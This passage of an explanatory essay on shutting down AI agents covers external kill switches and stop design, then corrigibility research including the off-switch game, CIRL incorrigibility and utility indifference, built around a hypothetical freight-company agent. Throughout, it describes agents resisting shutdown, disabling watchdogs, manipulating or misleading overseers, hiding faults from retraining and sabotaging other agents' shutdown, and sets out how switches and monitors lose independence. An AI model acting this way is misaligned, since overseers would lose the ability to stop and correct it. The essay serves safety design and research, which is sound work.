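The company could instead require a person to renew the agent's access. This is a dead man's switch, a control that stops a system unless someone keeps signalling that it may continue. On some trains, the driver has to keep a pedal pressed or the brakes come on. The engineer could confirm every half hour that the move looks right, and if she fell asleep, the agent would lose its access.

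People tend to bypass these controls when they become a nuisance. A driver can rest a weight on a pedal, and an engineer whose phone wakes her 17 times a night may write a script that confirms for her. The switch then shows only that the script is working. Asking for confirmation less often reduces the nuisance but gives a faulty agent more time to act.

A third method is to renew the password automatically, but only if independent evidence shows no problem. During a correct move, every record is in at least one of the two databases. A small program on another machine could check this against the databases' own logs and renew the password only if no records were missing. If it ran the check every 30 minutes, the agent would have lost its access within half an hour of the first wrong deletion, without waking anyone. The program would also have to close the agent's open connections, because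 they may stay open after the password expires.

None of this works if the agent can renew its own permission. The agent must not be able to reach the renewal program, press the engineer's button or change the clock that determines when the password expires.

### Abrupt and orderly stops

ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops on machinery, allows machine builders to choose between two kinds of stop. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately, while a category 1 stop cuts it only after the motors have brought the machine to a controlled halt. Neither is always safer. For example, a heavy grinding wheel may coast for a minute after an immediate power cut, when its motor could have braked it in seconds.

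Refusing model output to an agent resembles a category 0 stop. Sending the agent a message, waiting a minute and then refusing output resembles a category 1 stop. This is weaker than a machine's category 1 stop, in which engineers design the braking sequence as part of the emergency stop, because the orderly part of the freight company's stop would depend on the agent that has just been deleting the wrong records.

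The company can avoid this by having a separate program, which the agent cannot alter, do the clean-up. The engineer immediately stops accepting the agent's output, and the program then ends the agent's scripts, closes its connections and restores the last batch from a backup. Because the agent can no longer explain what it was doing, the program needs a record of every command the agent sent, which a tool gateway can keep.

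The company can do better still by arranging the work so that an abrupt stop does no harm. If it copies each record to the new database, checks the copy and only then deletes the original, every record is always in at least one database. A stop may leave some records in both, but a later run can find and remove the duplicates. The company shouldn't rely on the agent to follow this order. It can set a rule in the old database that blocks the deletion of any record without a confirmed copy, and can keep deleted records for a week before erasing them. With these rules, the agent's mistake would have done very little damage, however slowly anyone reacted.

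Under ISO 13850, a machine's emergency stop supplements guards and other protective measures and cannot replace them. For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent of a guard is what the NCSC calls a "robust sandbox", a confined environment that controls what the agent can communicate with, both on its own machine and over a network.

The standard also requires that resetting an emergency stop not restart the machine, which must wait for a separate command. The same rule makes sense for agents. If the engineer restores the job's permission to look at its records, the agent program may still be sending requests and would resume deleting at once. She should have to lift the stop and restart the job as two separate steps.

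Some stops are meant to be temporary. After the problems in its trial of a long-running model, OpenAI built a monitor that can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false. Because a mistaken pause does little harm, a designer can set the monitor to react to weaker evidence than would justify ending the job. But conditions may change during a pause. If the freight company's staff correct 50 records by hand while the agent waits, the agent may overwrite the corrections when it resumes, so it should reread the databases before continuing.

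### What a stop cannot undo

Suppose the freight company also lets an agent pay its fuel suppliers. The agent instructs the bank to pay £500 to the wrong account, and the bank accepts the instruction two seconds later. A minute after that, the engineer cuts off the agent's model output and revokes its credentials. The payment still goes through because the bank is already processing it and needs nothing more from the agent. To get the money back, the company has to ask the bank or the recipient, and either may refuse.

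A faster stop would reduce the number of such payments. An agent that sends one every two seconds could send about 17 during a 35-second lag, costing about £8,500. A limit at the bank would protect the company more. If the company instructs the bank to accept no more than £2,000 a day from the agent's account, it can lose at most £2,000 a day, even if nobody notices the problem until morning.

The company could also ask the bank to hold each payment to a new supplier for an hour, during which the engineer can cancel it. The hold helps only if it lasts long enough for the company to notice a mistake and act on it, and if the agent has no authority to shorten it.

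An email that a customer has read or a file that a stranger has downloaded also can't be taken back, and a short hold on outgoing messages gives the same protection. When nobody can reverse an action and no limit would reduce the harm to an acceptable level, the remaining option is to have a person approve each such action before it happens. This is one of the levels of human involvement that the NCSC asks organisations to choose between, and Heaton notes that the choice comes before any technical control. Approval is practical for three large payments a day, which take a few minutes to approve, but not for every step of a nine-hour database move.

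## The case that the agent itself must accept correction

Every control point described so far relies on a limit to what the agent can do. The authorisation service works because the freight company's agent can't get into the provider's computers, and the payment limit works because the agent can't change the bank's rules. People who argue that the agent itself must accept correction expect such limits to fail as models become more capable. Once an agent could defeat a switch, the switch would protect its owner only if the agent didn't try.

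A small calculation shows why both conditions matter. Take the earlier switch that fails 5% of the time for ordinary reasons. In runs where something has gone wrong with the agent, let *r* be the chance that the agent tries to disable the switch and *s* the chance that it succeeds if it tries. The switch then fails with probability

*rs* + (1 − *rs*) × 0.05.

| | Attempts succeed 10% of the time | Attempts succeed 90% of the time |
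|---|---|---|
| The agent tries in 40% of faulty runs | 8.8% | 39.2% |
| The agent tries in 1% of faulty runs | 5.1% | 5.9% |

The increase in skill makes the switch more than four times as likely to fail if the agent often resists, but adds less than one percentage point to the chance of failure if it hardly ever resists. Better barriers reduce *s*, and a disposition to accept correction reduces *r*. The people who build barriers have to succeed again with each new model, whereas the disposition would remain useful as the agent became more skilled, provided the agent kept it.

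### Why most goals give a reason to avoid shutdown

The usual explanation for why an agent might resist being switched off is that shutdown interferes with almost any task. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro argued that a robot built to play chess would resist being turned off unless its designers took special precautions. The robot would not need to fear death to resist, because being off would stop it from winning games. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, quotes Omohundro's description of such drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

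The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the argument more general in 2012. Some intermediate aims make an agent more likely to achieve a wide range of final goals, so he expected many intelligent agents to pursue them. These aims include staying in operation, acquiring resources and preserving current goals.

Suppose the freight company's agent has the single goal of finishing the move, and there is a 10% chance that the engineer will stop it. Its chance of finishing is then at most 90%. If it can disable the watchdog in a few seconds, doing so raises that chance to nearly 100%.

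Explaining to the agent that it has the wrong goal wouldn't necessarily help. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) point out in *Corrigibility* that an agent may understand that its programmers meant to give it a different goal and still have a reason to prevent the change, because a future in which it pursues another goal is worse by the standard of its current one.

A kind goal doesn't remove the problem either. Clark argues that an agent devoted to human welfare has a strong reason not to kill the people who can override it, but much less reason not to manipulate them so that they never use the override, even though it still works. Suppose an agent promotes the total welfare of a million people, three of whom can stop it. If misleading those three harms nobody else, it reduces welfare by at most three people's worth. If the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that they will stop it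 and so reduce total welfare by 1%, removing that chance raises expected welfare by 1,000 people's worth.

Clark's result holds only if the agent adds up welfare across people, treats its goal as settled and expects no benefit from being corrected. An agent that thought it might be mistaken would have a reason to keep its overseers able to correct it. This is why some designs make the agent unsure of its goal.

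Philosophers dispute how strong the general argument is. According to Clark, Dmitri Gallow finds that an agent with randomly chosen desires would be biased towards some choices, such as those that keep its options open, but that we shouldn't think it more likely than not to choose what promotes its own survival. David Thorstad doubts that the mathematical theorems on power-seeking establish as much as people claim. Clark replies to Gallow that stopping early by definition sets back any goal that takes time to achieve. But Clark concedes that this shows only the direction of the incentive, not its size, so we can't use it to predict what an agent will do.

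Experiments haven't settled the matter. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the evidence for self-preservation as weakly positive, based on two studies, and concludes that this evidence can't yet distinguish reasoning about survival from simpler responses to how researchers set up the scenarios. Neither study looked at slower strategies, such as hiding abilities or gathering resources, which would matter most for a switch that an agent had hours to prepare for. The instrumental argument is therefore a good reason to design against resistance, though it doesn't reliably predict how often agents will resist.

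### Four demands on a corrigible agent

Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong proposed that designers remove the incentive to resist. They set at least four demands on a corrigible agent:

1. The agent must at least tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It must not attempt to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It should tend to repair safety measures that break, such as a shutdown button, or at least tell the programmers about the fault.
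4. It must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates other agents, which must also be corrigible.

Only the first demand is about responding to a stop order. The others cover much that an external switch can't provide. If the freight company's agent accidentally deleted the watchdog at eleven o'clock, the third demand would require it to tell the engineer at once, rather than leaving her to discover the loss at two. Under the fourth, the agent could start a second agent or schedule a clean-up only if she could stop them too.

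*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) addresses two gaps that obedience leaves. First, an obedient agent is safe only if the person in charge orders it to stop when necessary, so she must know enough about what it is doing. An agent can leave her without that information even if it has deceived nobody. Second, stopping must itself do no harm, so the agent has to reach a safe state as well as halt.

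Penalising the agent for interfering with the stop is an obvious way to get all this, but the agent can still gain from interference that the penalty doesn't cover. Suppose finishing the move is worth 1 to the agent and altering the watchdog carries a penalty of 0.5. Removing the 10% chance of a stop gains the agent only 0.1, so it leaves the watchdog alone. But a falsely reassuring progress report might cut the chance of a stop from 10% to 2%, which gains the agent 0.08 with no penalty. If the designers also penalise false reports, the agent has a reason to write a true one that omits the worrying part.

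Soares and colleagues reject this approach because an agent facing a penalty would still search for methods that the designers' definition doesn't cover. They think running such a search is a mistake even if everyone expects it to fail. As an analogy, they say nobody would fix a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. They think an external barrier has the same weakness and that it is "unwise to build a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot".

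This argument shows that a barrier is a poor substitute for a well-designed agent, but not that a company should do without one when it doesn't know its agent's character. None of the formal designs that Soares and colleagues examined in 2015 met all their conditions, so they had no finished alternative to offer. The agents in their analysis also maximise a precisely defined score, which nobody writes into a language model in that form.

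### Training an agent to accept correction

Developers of language models mostly try to instill a disposition to accept correction through training, which is meant to change how the model weighs considerations. Instructing the model to allow shutdown is a weaker measure. After reviewing experiments on such instructions, Perez concludes that an instruction is only another consideration for the model to weigh, however firmly the developer phrases it.

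Corrigibility is an attractive training target because it seems narrower than everything people value, which a developer would have to teach an agent for it to act well without supervision. Nayebi (2026) describes corrigibility as a more neutral aim, which only requires the agent to remain open to correction, shutdown or modification if it goes astray. People who disagree about what an agent should do might still agree that someone should be able to stop it.

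Paul Christiano, who then worked at OpenAI, argued in a 2017 essay also titled *Corrigibility* that developers don't have to hit this target exactly. In his view, an agent that is corrigible enough will help its overseers find and fix its remaining faults, and so become more corrigible over time. He described this as a broad basin of attraction, meaning that many different starting points lead to the same result.

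Suppose an agent starts with 100 faults and, in each round of retraining, reveals 80% of those that remain. If the engineers fix every fault it reveals, less than one is left on average after three rounds. But if five of the original faults cause the agent to conceal those same five, retraining never gets the total below five, and those are the faults the engineers most needed to find.

Christiano's claim therefore depends on whether faults of this kind are rare and whether people can find them without the agent's help. Yudkowsky is pessimistic, arguing in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that corrigibility runs counter to behaviour that is useful for almost any goal. If so, a more capable agent would tend to become less corrigible. No one has decisively tested either claim, because a test would need an agent capable enough to benefit from concealment and a reliable way to detect that concealment.

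In *Corrigibility as Singular Target* (2024), Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that corrigibility should be an agent's only goal. If the freight company's agent cares about being correctable and also about finishing the move, the second goal gives it a reason to avoid correction whenever the two conflict. An agent that cared only about being correctable would have no such reason. It would still move the records, because carrying out its overseers' instructions is part of being corrigible.

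The main objection is that such an agent has no values of its own that would make it refuse a bad order. If its overseer told it to defraud the fuel suppliers, it might check that he understood the consequences and then do it. It would do the same for anyone who took the overseer's place. Harms's proposal moves much of the danger from the agent to whoever controls it, which may be an improvement if that person answers to a court or a board.

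Anthropic has chosen a middle course for Claude. Its constitution, published in January 2026, describes the character it hopes to train into the model. The company asks Claude to have good values but, during the present period of AI development, to give priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight. Claude may object openly and refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but it should not lie to its overseers, sabotage their work, copy itself out of their control or resist shutdown. If Claude has strong evidence that someone has stolen its weights, it should stop helping and become passive, but even then it should not resist shutdown.

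Unlike Harms's agent, Claude is supposed to be able to refuse the fraud. But this means it has values that can conflict with a stop order. An agent that cares about the freight company's customers could conclude that halting the move would hurt them. Anthropic wants Claude to prioritize oversight in such cases even if it finds the arguments for doing so unconvincing.

Anthropic presents good values and acceptance of oversight as insurance for each other. If training fails to instil one, the other should limit the damage. The main objection is that both come from the same training process, so a flaw in it could cause a common-cause failure that spoils both.

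### How a switch loses its independence

The freight company might install a switch that its agent can't alter, then find a few years later that the switch no longer works as intended, although nobody has touched it. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists properties that make a system hard to unplug, including speed, redundancy, copying and other people's dependence on it. Several of these can develop even if the agent never resists.

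Dependence on the agents makes people reluctant to use the switch. Suppose a day without the agents costs the freight company £10,000 in their first year. One night an alarm goes off with a 5% chance of being real, and a real fault would cause £1 million of damage. The expected damage is £50,000, so the manager stops the agents for a day. Three years later the agents also book the drivers and pay the suppliers, so a day without them costs £200,000 and the same alarm no longer justifies a stop.

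According to the essay, dependence on AI systems, both emotional and economic, will probably be the most immediate obstacle to unplugging them. A corrigible agent wouldn't remove this dependence, because the managers chose to rely on it, but it could at least warn them that their staff no longer know how to book a driver by hand.

**Copies** are partly a result of good engineering. Programmers try to avoid single points of failure and plan for some of their machines losing power. A service that survives a power cut by moving to another data centre will also survive an attempt to stop it by cutting the power. Software is also easy to copy, and people who copy an agent for convenience may not register the copies.

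Making each copy corrigible may not be enough. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond) uses a mathematical model to show that individually corrigible agents can become incorrigible as a group once each takes account of what the others may do. The freight company could have a simpler version of this problem even if its agents don't act strategically. If it tells each agent to take over the jobs of any agent that goes offline, the engineer can stop one agent, but another may resume its deletions.

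**Speed** takes the decision to stop agents away from people. An engineer can't follow hundreds of agents that each act every few seconds, so the company has a monitoring model watch them and order any stop. The switch is as far from the agents' reach as before, but its use now depends on another AI system. If the monitor is a version of the same model, it may miss the same faults.

The monitor's disposition also matters in that arrangement. Financial Express reports that Amelie Knecht and colleagues, in *Shutdown Sabotage Propensities in Multi-Agent Systems* (September 2026), found AI agents interfering with another agent's shutdown in 38.3% of runs across 17 models, compared with 8.4% of control runs. The experiments took place in controlled environments and don't show that agents would defeat a properly designed switch in real use. According to etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung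 in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026), shutdown becomes a less certain safeguard when people delegate monitoring or switching off to agents.

**AI-written infrastructure** may be the hardest change to notice. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. That figure covers all of Anthropic's code, so it doesn't show how much of any stop mechanism Claude wrote. But a stop mechanism depends on a lot of ordinary software, such as the login service and the tools that install updates.

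Human review is the obvious safeguard, but it gets harder as the number of changes rises. Suppose a company merges 1,000 changes a week, AI writes 800 of them, and a careful review takes half an hour. Reviewing the AI-written changes would take 400 hours a week, or ten people working full time. A company short of reviewers will be tempted to have a model review them instead. One copy of the model might then write the check in the inference engine, another might write the tests for it, and a third might approve both. If the model misunderstands when a cached permission expires, all three copies may make the same mistake.

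In this example, the company gradually gave its models the access that the original design denied them, and no agent had to break in. A company that can't keep its models away from the switch needs models that would protect the switch, and this is the strongest practical argument for wanting the agent to accept correction. The third and fourth of Soares and colleagues' demands would require the agent to report the faulty check and keep the switch working.

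### The externalist's reply

Those who favour external stops answer that a company can inspect a switch but not a model's disposition to accept correction. An engineer can read the switch's code, which looks up a job's identifier and returns yes or no, and can trace who has permission to change it. The disposition is spread across billions of numbers that nobody can yet interpret well enough to confirm that it is there. People judge it mainly from behaviour, and *Can't we just unplug it?* argues that watching behaviour can't provide a general guarantee unless people also understand the mechanism that produces it.

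So in the calculation above, an engineer can often find out why *s* is low but has to estimate *r* from past conduct. The estimate is least reliable for situations the agent hasn't met, such as the first time it can defeat the switch.

Externalists can also answer the claim that a capable agent will get around any barrier. Perez observes that when a model produces output resisting its own shutdown, the output does nothing until a program executes it. People can therefore always put a control between the model and the world. This reply is sound but limited, because a control point provides no real control if a company gives the program wide permissions and stops reading its logs. Output can also have an effect without any program acting on it, as when a person reads a misleading progress report.

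Companies can also largely choose whether their controls stay independent of the AI. A company can let AI write most of its software and still require people to write and review the few components that stop the AI. If only ten of the 1,000 weekly changes affect those components, reviewing them takes five hours. Identifying those ten is harder, because a change to the login service may affect the stop even if nothing in the change refers to it.

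A company can use both approaches, and each does things the other does badly. A cooperative agent can report faults and clean up after itself, and a switch still works when training has failed. The switch's logs can also record a blocked attempt by the agent to change the switch, which shows that the agent doesn't fully accept correction. The combination loses its value if years of good behaviour persuade the company to relax the switch, because the company then relies on the agent's disposition alone.

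### Evidence that independence is holding

Because independence can disappear while the switch stays the same, the company has to look for evidence about the arrangements around it.

| What may have eroded | Evidence that independence is holding |
|---|---|
| Willingness to use the switch | The company stops all its agents for a day, and staff keep the essential work going. |
| Coverage of every copy | A count of running agents, based on processor use and network traffic, matches the register. |
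| Time to react | With the newest model, the time from first fault to stop is still shorter than the time the agent needs to do unacceptable damage. |
| Human control of the software | Named people can explain each component in the stop path, and change records show that no agent account has altered one. |
| The barrier itself | Skilled testers with the agent's permissions, and the newest model to help them, fail to reach the switch. |
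| Independent judgement | Staff who see only the database's logs reach the same decision about stopping as staff who also see the agent's reports. |

If the logs contain no attempts to alter the switch, the agent may accept correction, or the logs may not record such attempts. The company can check by having a tester make a harmless forbidden change and seeing whether it appears in the log. A shutdown day is also weaker evidence if staff have prepared for it for several weeks than if they learned of it that morning.

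All of the evidence goes out of date. A new model may be able to reach a switch that its predecessor couldn't, and a month of software updates may connect the switch to something an agent controls. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, allowed for this in an executive order of 18 September 2026 on emergency shutdown mechanisms for the most capable models. According to Financial Express, the order says independent verification of the mechanisms' effectiveness should be ongoing. For the freight company, that would mean repeating the checks whenever it changes the agent's model or permissions, or the software the stop depends on.

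## Agents that allow shutdown because they are unsure of their goal

An agent that is trying to do what its overseer wants, but isn't sure what that is, may have no reason to avoid shutdown. If the overseer tries to switch it off, the agent learns that its plan is probably bad.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) modeled this idea mathematically in *The Off-Switch Game*. A robot and a human both want whatever benefits the human. She knows how much a certain action would benefit her, while the robot has only an estimate. The robot moves first. It can switch itself off, take the action without asking (disabling its off switch if necessary), or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off. The switch works unless the robot disables it, and nothing prevents the robot from doing so.

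### What the agent gains by waiting

Suppose the freight company's agent finds a table of old customer complaints and doesn't know whether the company wants to keep it. Deleting the table is worth +10 to the company if nobody needs it and −10 if somebody does. The agent thinks there is a 60% chance that nobody needs it. Deleting the table without asking is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0.

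If the agent waits, and the engineer always knows the right answer, she allows the deletion 60% of the time and stops it the other 40%. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, which is 4 more than acting, because the engineer can stop the agent when it is wrong.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If the human always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better if the agent thinks the action could turn out to be good or bad.

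But engineers make mistakes. If she gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whether or not the deletion is a good idea, waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*.

This is more than 2 only when *e* is below 40%. If she decided by tossing a coin, waiting would be worth 1, so the agent would do better to ignore her.

Now suppose the agent is 95% sure that nobody needs the table. Acting is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10*e*, so the agent waits only if she is wrong less than 5% of the time.

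| | Agent 60% sure | Agent 95% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | 2 | 9 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for an engineer who is never wrong | 6 | 9.5 |
| Wait for an engineer who is wrong 10% of the time | 5 | 8.5 |
| Wait for an engineer who is wrong 30% of the time | 3 | 6.5 |

When the possible gain and loss are equal, an agent that leans towards acting will wait only if the engineer is less likely to be wrong than the agent is. An engineer who is wrong 10% of the time would keep control of an agent that is less than 90% sure it should act, but lose control of one that is more sure. So as agents get better at predicting what people want, people have to make fewer mistakes to keep the same control.

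An agent should sometimes ignore the person using it. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But an overconfident agent could ignore a competent engineer in the same way. At the extreme, an agent that is certain what the company wants will defer only to someone who never makes a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result in a version where the agent estimates the human's preferences from what she communicates. It concludes that developers should avoid building agents on models that don't account for their own uncertainty.

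Making an agent as unsure as possible about its goal would leave it unable to tell which actions are worth proposing. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty gave it a stronger reason to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from.

Waiting for a human can also do more harm than good. The agent that is 95% sure gains only 0.5 by consulting a perfect engineer, so it does better to act immediately if waiting until she wakes up would lose the company 1. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), citing earlier work by Freedman and Gleave, points out that the original result requires human feedback to involve no such loss.

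### Why false stops weaken deference

With a single error rate, the human is as likely to stop a good action as to allow a bad one. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) extended the model to any belief the agent might have and any pattern of human error in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*. They found that the agent's choice depends on five numbers: the chance that the action is good, the average gain if it is, the average loss if it isn't, and the chance that the human decides correctly in each case.

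It follows from their calculation that an agent which would otherwise act will wait if the harm the engineer's stops prevent is greater than the benefit they lose:

chance action is bad × chance she stops a bad action × average loss
\> chance action is good × chance she stops a good action × average gain.

The agent that is 95% sure its action is good will wait for an engineer who never stops a good action but misses half of the bad ones. Her stops prevent an average loss of 0.05 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.25 and forgo no gains. The agent will act without asking an engineer who catches every bad action but also stops 10% of the good ones, because his stops prevent an average loss of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 but forgo an average gain of 0.95 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.95.

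This is awkward for a company that wants its night staff to stop the agent whenever they are in doubt, because the agent has less reason to leave the switch working the more often they stop it unnecessarily.

An agent has more reason to defer when its mistake would do more harm. If deleting a table that somebody needs counts as a loss of 100 rather than 10, the agent that is 95% sure will wait for an engineer who wrongly allows or wrongly blocks the deletion up to about 34% of the time. A confident agent can therefore still defer if it realistically estimates how bad its own mistake would be.

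### When the agent's beliefs are wrong

In the calculations so far, the agent's confidence is justified. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) considers what happens when programmers make a mistake. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the wider framework behind the off-switch game, a robot learns a person's preferences from her actions.

Suppose a bug makes the freight company's agent 99.9% sure that nobody needs the table, when the evidence supports only 60%. The engineer is wrong 5% of the time. The agent calculates that acting is worth 9.98 and waiting 9.49, so it deletes the table. At the correct 60%, acting is worth 2 and waiting 5.5. If the bug made the agent completely certain, a stop order couldn't change the agent's estimate, because the agent would conclude that the engineer was mistaken.

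Carey's own examples use a different bug. There is a 10% chance that the agent's reward function, the formula it uses to score outcomes, has a plus sign where it should have a minus. In half of these cases, the agent's preferred action leaves the human 50 worse off, but the agent scores it as a gain of 54 and ignores her orders. This happens in 5% of all cases, so her average loss from it is 2.5. She can never gain more than 2 in the other cases, so she would do better without the agent. Carey writes that a wrong prior, meaning wrong starting beliefs, would cause the same problem "with trivial modification".

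Giving the faulty agent the option of shutting down doesn't help, because it has no incentive to take it. Forcing it to obey a shutdown order raises its average value to the human to 0.9. But if the agent can find a way to avoid situations in which she can give the order, the expected loss returns.

As with an ordinary stop message, the fault that makes the agent do harm also removes its reason to accept a stop.

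As a remedy, Milli and colleagues propose having the agent follow orders for a trial period and act independently afterwards only if its model of the human predicted those orders well. Carey replies that an agent with a faulty model of the world could still pass. Suppose the engineer always tells the agent to archive old records, but the agent's model treats archiving and deleting as the same action. The agent predicts every order correctly during the trial and then starts deleting records.

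Carey thinks the framework could include a small, verified shutdown module that overrides the agent's choices, as long as the agent has no incentive to remove the module even when much of its other programming is wrong. He considers the theorems "no substitute for a working shutdown button" unless designers can make the rest of the agent almost perfect.

Deference can also fail without a programming mistake. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) points out that the original result depends on the agent wanting to learn, which is guaranteed only if the agent maximises expected value and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may prefer not to ask, because the answer might mislead it. Designers could avoid building such agents, but Neth replies that many people are cautious in this way and may want their agents to be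 as well. Exact updating also generally takes too much computation, so a real agent would have to approximate it. An agent that knew this could sometimes rationally refuse free information.

The agent may also misunderstand the reply. If the engineer is never wrong but the agent misreads 6% of her answers, the effect is the same as if she were wrong 6% of the time. An agent that is 95% sure would then act without asking.

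### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the original game, the human knows everything the robot knows, but an agent that has spent hours working in a database usually knows things the engineer doesn't. Garber and colleagues found that in such cases, even an agent that wants exactly what a perfectly rational human wants may do better by acting without waiting for her decision.

In their example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant has some code for the job and knows whether it is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

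| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, she has to decide without knowing which code it has. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth +2, so she agrees. Always waiting is therefore worth +1 on average across the two versions.

They can do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when it has modern code. It sometimes runs legacy code on the wrong version, but that does little harm. Because it asks only about modern code, she knows what she is approving. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75.

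The assistant can fix this by telling her which code it has. She can then approve only the two good combinations, which raises the average to 2, and the assistant can always wait for her decision. Garber and colleagues prove that if an AI can tell the human everything it has observed, it can always defer without lowering the expected payoff.

Narrowing the information gap between the person and the AI without closing it can make the AI defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always waits when the person knows only the first digit of the version number. When she knows the whole number, the two do best if the assistant runs one of the two types of code without asking. With her extra knowledge, they can run the code in every case except the most harmful one, but only if the assistant sometimes acts alone. Garber and colleagues also found cases in which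 the AI defers less when it can send more messages, but still too few to share everything.

Garber and colleagues argue that these agents may still be a concern even though, in the model, they skip the question only when doing so benefits the human, because the model's payoffs may leave out some of what people care about. The freight company, for example, might value being able to stop its agent even when a stop would lower the expected payoff. Garber and colleagues don't know how often such cases arise outside constructed examples.

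### Learning elsewhere and then deciding alone

In the original game, the agent can learn what the human wants only from her decision about the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what she wants from those sources, and then decide for itself.

Suppose the agent that is 60% sure about the complaints table can search the company's emails to find out whether anyone needs it, with a 2% chance of error. The engineer is wrong 10% of the time. Waiting for her is worth 5, while disabling the switch, reading the emails and deciding alone is worth 6 − 0.2 = 5.8. The agent gains by disabling the switch because she might stop it by mistake.

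If the agent is working out what the company wants, the company also gains 0.8. The danger is that the agent may be working out something slightly different. *updated deference*, a page on the discussion site LessWrong, calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Designers have to give the agent a rule for inferring people's wishes from evidence. If the rule is flawed, more evidence makes the agent more certain of a wrong answer, until nothing an overseer says would change its mind. An agent that foresees this has a reason to avoid shutdown even while it is still unsure.

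Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. The AI has a reason to keep people alive until it has asked them what the colour is.

Limiting how much the agent learns doesn't solve the problem, according to *updated deference*. If the agent believes that people's behaviour reveals little about its goal, it has little reason to think people would pursue that goal better than it would. If it believes that no evidence can settle what its goal is, it will act on an average of the remaining possibilities, which works like a fixed goal.

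Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors, replied to this objection in an exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky that Astral Codex Ten published. Russell argues that finding a rule for learning human values is progress, just as having a method for calculating square roots is better than guessing the root of an enormous number. He also maintains that the AI would still let people switch it off. Yudkowsky agrees that a correct rule would almost certainly be much simpler than a full list of human preferences, but denies that this helps with shutdown. He argues that people would have no need to stop an agent with a perfect rule, and that an agent with a flawed rule would do better by its own standard if it avoided being stopped.

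Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for an agent that can keep running while it learns nearly everything it needs without its overseers. The freight company's agent can't do that if the engineer knows things that nobody has written down. Uncertainty might therefore make today's agents defer in many ordinary cases, but a company shouldn't assume that agents will still defer as they improve.

### What this means for an external switch

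The off-switch game shows when an agent would want to keep a switch. Suppose the agent that is 60% sure discovers that its switch is broken. It can expect a payoff of 2 by acting without the switch, or 6 with a working switch and a perfect engineer. It therefore has a reason to report the fault, and would give up as much as 4 to have the switch repaired. The agent that is 95% sure would give up at most 0.5, and nothing if the engineer were wrong more than 5% of the time.

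But in the game, the switch always works unless the agent disables it, so the game can't show that a real switch is secure. In the earlier calculation, uncertainty can lower *r*, the chance that the agent tries to disable the switch, but it doesn't affect *s*, the chance that an attempt succeeds. It also doesn't prevent an agent from deleting the watchdog by accident.

The result also applies only to an agent that already tries to maximise a person's utility, and *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) describes building one as a difficult open problem. Astral Codex Ten explains that the usual training methods have no obvious place to insert uncertainty about the goal. Russell replies that this is true of deep learning, the method behind today's language models, but not of every possible design. Even if he is right, a company using a language model can't assume that the result applies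 to that model.

An external switch, by contrast, removes the agent's option to act without permission. Suppose the engineer is wrong 30% of the time. An agent that is 95% sure its action is good would rather act, with an expected payoff of 9, than wait for the engineer's decision, with an expected payoff of 6.5. If it can't get around the switch, its only alternative to waiting is to switch itself off, with a payoff of 0, so it waits.

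If the agent's confidence is justified, the switch lowers the company's average payoff by 2.5, because the engineer stops some deletions that should go ahead. If the true chance is 60%, the switch raises the average payoff by 1, because waiting is worth 3 and acting is worth 2. With the switch, the company accepts some mistakes by the engineer in return for protection against the agent's overconfidence.

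## Agents designed to have no stake in being shut down

An agent that defers to its overseer in order to learn from them may stop deferring once it has learned enough. Several other designs try to make the agent indifferent to being shut down, so that it has no reason to resist, however much it knows. Most of these designs leave the agent's goal unchanged, even if it is wrong, and change only how shutdown affects the agent's choices.

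### Compensating the agent for a stop

In 2010, Stuart Armstrong proposed utility indifference, one of the earliest of these designs. Whenever someone stops the agent, it receives as much value as it would have expected from continuing.

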